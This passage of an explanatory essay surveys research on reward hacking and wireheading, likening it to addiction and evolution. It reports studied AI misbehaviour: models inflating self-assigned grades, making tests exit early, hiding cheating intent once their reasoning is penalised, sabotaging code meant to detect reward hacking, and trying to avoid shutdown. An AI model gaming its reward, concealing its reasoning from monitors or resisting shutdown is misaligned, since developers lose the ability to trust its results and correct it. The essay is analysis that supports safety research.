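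This rule resembles a general safeguard, because it doesn't need a list of forbidden tricks and should apply to tricks nobody has thought of. But the agent needs suitable beliefs about the task, which the researchers worked out in the simulation from two states they knew to be honest. A designer would need similar reference points in the real world, and natural selection would have faced the same difficulty with fitness. The proof also covers only an agent that takes a single action.

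### Judging plans by the current reward function

In a paper first released in 2019, Everitt and colleagues study agents that judge plans as the paperclip machine does. Each agent predicts a plan's results and scores them with its current reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each situation.

Their main example is a game in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the program mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The robot can visit a user who will correct the program, or step on special tiles that reverse the value of rocks or diamonds. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and only the contents of the goal area at the end count.

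| Plan | Reward the robot will receive | Score by its current function | Score by the designers' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and bring both rocks | 2 | **2** | −2 |
| Reverse the value of diamonds and bring everything | **3** | 1 | −1 |
| Let the user correct the program and bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | **1** |

A robot that maximises the reward it receives tampers with the program and collects a reward of 3. A robot that evaluates plans with its current reward function does not tamper, because it predicts that doing so would put an unwanted diamond in the goal area. This protects it from counterfeit reward but also preserves a mistaken goal. It avoids the user and brings rocks, which is the worst outcome for its designers.

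Such a robot is easier to correct if it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, even if this isn't true. It then has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. In the original game, it passes the user on its way, gets the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also doesn't protect its reward function from accidental damage.

Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended goal. A robot built this way goes to the user as soon as possible if it considers the user trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues warn that its drive to gather information could become a problem, for example if it interrogated the user by force.

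None of this stops a robot from feeding its own reward function false inputs. In another version of the game, the robot can put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera. If the current function counts diamonds in the camera image, it will score the pictures highly. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the robot according to its beliefs about where the diamonds are, an idea from Bill Hibbard. A robot that has taped a picture to its lens may still believe that the real diamond is across the room. The approach works only if the designers can read the robot's beliefs accurately, which is difficult when those beliefs are spread across a large neural network.

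### Early experiments and self-graded work

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) describes an attempt to produce addiction in an artificial agent playing the video game Snake. The snake grows each time it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" fruit that gave more reward than an ordinary seed but made the snake grow much faster, which would make it harder to steer later. The ordinary seed was worth 20 points and added one unit of length. The drug was worth 30 points and added four units in one experiment, and 120 points and eight units in another.

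Agents trained with the drug scored lower than agents in a game where the fruit gave no points and no growth. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition under which addiction should occur. They said their stronger drug met it, but by their formula a drug on their 8-by-8 board would have to be worth more than 55 times as much as a seed, and theirs was worth six times as much. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so addiction could still have occurred, but the experiment doesn't confirm the condition. The drug's points also counted towards the agent's official score, unlike those of a true counterfeit. The results are better evidence that agents can get stuck in poor strategies than that they become addicted.

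Language models can provide a clearer test. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news stories. In the first condition, an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

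When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. The model overrated its summaries by about 0.92 when its grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The difference of 0.37 is the best estimate of how much control over the reward increased the overrating. Part of the remaining 0.55 may be an artefact, because the outside measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

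Self-grading caused less inflation where the right answer was clearer; for film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and cheat at the same time. Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only small models and a very simple form of cheating.

### What training on faulty rewards does

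Larger models have found more varied ways to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a model that learned during training to make programs exit before the tests could fail. It often stated its intention to cheat in the reasoning it wrote before answering, where another model could detect it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

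Training a model to cheat on some tasks can change how it behaves in other situations. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a thousand examples of cheating in harmless tasks, such as including words that a grader was looking for without writing a good answer. The models also cheated in new settings and chose less knowledgeable graders when they could. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down in some tests, though its training examples covered neither behaviour.

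Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found similar effects when a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They told a model about possible exploits and trained it on programming tasks where those exploits worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of trials. Because they chose vulnerable tasks and described the exploits to the model, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

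The effect depended on how the instructions described cheating. When they said it was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A false reward apparently does more damage when the model learns to see itself as a rule-breaker. A possible human parallel is the difference between taking morphine on prescription and taking it illegally, but it isn't clear whether anything similar happens in people.

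Cheating can also distort measurements of what AI systems can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust, and tasks that long are beyond the range it can measure reliably.

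### Does a trained agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes a common assumption behind this work, arguing that reward changes an agent after it acts and that the agent need not represent or want it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the processes that were active at the time, which were mostly about rubbish. The robot may later discover what the button does, but it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to keep pressing the button and less rubbish would reach the bin. Many people use the same foresight to avoid drugs.

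In some idealised learning algorithms, the agent tries every action often enough to find the one with the highest reward. Turner observes that a person who learned this way would eventually cross the world for cocaine. Real agents never try most actions, so training can't reinforce those actions. He accepts that people care somewhat about pleasure. He thinks most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. He expects trained agents to care about reward too, but less than they care about other things.

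Several researchers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano argued that if a system understands the world well, doing whatever leads to reward should get it more reward than completing the task, so training should tend to select the reward-seeking strategy. He also thought humans were weak evidence for Turner's view, because the brain does much besides learning from reward. For example, people's fear of death and hopes for their children don't obviously come from that kind of learning.

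Byrnes took a middle position, arguing that a trained agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent might come to value either or both. An agent that valued completing the task could then avoid situations where reward and task completion diverge. Lukas Finnveden answered that this is plausible if they diverge only in rare cases, such as when the agent could seize control of the reward button. But if human graders make small mistakes all the time, he argued, the agent can regularly earn a little more reward by thinking about what will impress them, and it can't avoid learning this.

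Jacob Cannell raised a different problem. An agent that can predict how a reward would change its values should also be able to predict the reward itself, so it should seek the reward unless something else matters to it. In his view, people refuse drugs partly because pleasure is only one thing they want, and in the long term they plan more to keep power over their future than to get pleasure.

Turner later limited his essay to "model-free" training, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a model of the consequences. But such training can still produce an agent that tracks reward closely. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks with memory on a series of gambling games, then stopped changing the networks. In new games, the networks still used the rewards they received to find the most rewarding option. This doesn't settle whether they valued reward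 for its own sake, since the task was to collect it.

Reward hacking can happen whoever is right about this. Llama could inflate its grades because it sometimes happened to give itself high marks, and training made those marks more common. It didn't need to want reward or even know that there was any. What an agent wants matters more when it meets an opportunity that didn't occur in training. Taylor's models looked for lenient graders, which suggests that they had learned something broader than a few tricks, but that could just as easily be a general habit of cheating as a desire for high scores.

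### Patches, outcome checks and foresight

When developers discover an exploit, they can block it. If a model passes tests by making programs exit early, they can count every early exit as a failure. Like a narrow aversion, this patch rarely rejects anything good, because few honest solutions depend on the trick, but it may miss the next exploit, which could look quite different. Baker's results show that penalising visible signs of cheating can even make the problem worse, because it may teach the model to hide them. Patches are still useful. In MacDiarmid's experiments, the wider misbehaviour developed along with the cheating, so preventing the model from learning to cheat also prevented the wider misbehaviour.

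A limit on reward can still leave cheating more rewarding than honest work. Africa and Ting analyse an agent whose reward can never exceed 1. If cheating always earns 1 and honest work earns at most 0.2, cheating is better by at least 0.8 at every choice, however far ahead the agent looks. The limit prevents the false reward from growing without bound, as it can in Redish's model of drug addiction, but it doesn't make honest work more attractive. Satiety would help more, because an agent that had received enough reward from honest work would have no further reason to cheat.

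Independent checks of outcomes are the closest practical equivalent of a general safeguard. They can catch exploits that the developers didn't foresee, because they examine whether the work was done rather than how the model obtained its score. Outside grading removed the incentive for grade inflation in Africa and Ting's experiment, and METR's estimate of 11.3 hours depended on distinguishing real success from cheating.

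But a check stops being independent once developers train a model to pass it. The outside measure of summaries, for instance, counted shared words, so a model trained on it for long enough could learn to include likely words instead of summarising well. Developers can keep some checks out of training, but if they repeatedly discard models that fail a check and release one that passes, they are still selecting for passing, whether or not the model has the quality the check is meant to measure. Each check also covers only the benefit it measures. A hidden test may show that a program gives the wrong answer, but not that it is insecure or that nobody needed it. Developers therefore end up with a collection of checks, somewhat like the separate mechanisms that a fly uses to detect usable sugar and a reed warbler uses to detect a strange egg.

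Foresight can protect an agent from false rewards that no patch or check covers, but only if the agent already has good goals. Otherwise it may use foresight to protect bad ones, as the robot did with its preference for rocks. The order of training therefore matters. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, and compares this to keeping cocaine away from a child too young to understand addiction.

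That advice is hard to follow with language models. They learn much about human goals from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they could in principle judge an exploit by those goals. MacDiarmid's model had this background and learned to cheat anyway. Each reinforced exploit can also change the goals the model uses to judge the next one, as Byrnes thinks a first dose of cocaine changes a person's goals. If developers make a model defend its goals firmly, they may find it harder to correct any goal they got wrong.

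### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Designers can anticipate harm, while natural selection can respond only to past harm. A developer can imagine an exploit, build a test for it, and fix the reward function before training any model on it. If a model learns to exploit the reward function anyway, the developer can restore an earlier copy. Designers can also put the reward mechanism on a separate computer, whereas an animal's reward system is inside its body, where substances the animal eats can reach it through the bloodstream. So the absence of a general safeguard in humans wouldn't prove that engineers can't build one.

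In other respects, designers have a harder problem. An ancestral human might have met a strong counterfeit reward a few times a year, if at all, whereas a training run can include millions of attempts, all of them scored. A model that stumbles on an exploit once in 100,000 attempts would find it about 100 times in ten million, even if it learned nothing. Because each success makes the exploit more likely, the real number could be far higher. Counterfeits can therefore go from a tiny share of the model's rewards to most of them within a single run. By then, even a check that often rejected honest work could be justified under the cost-benefit condition for a safeguard, though it would not have been at the start.

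Training also pushes in the opposite direction from natural selection. Selection slowly works against animals that neglect food and offspring for a false reward. When a model gets a higher reward by cheating, training strengthens whatever made it cheat, because the training process does not distinguish that reward from one earned as intended. The loss falls on the developers and users, who have to notice it before they can do anything about it.
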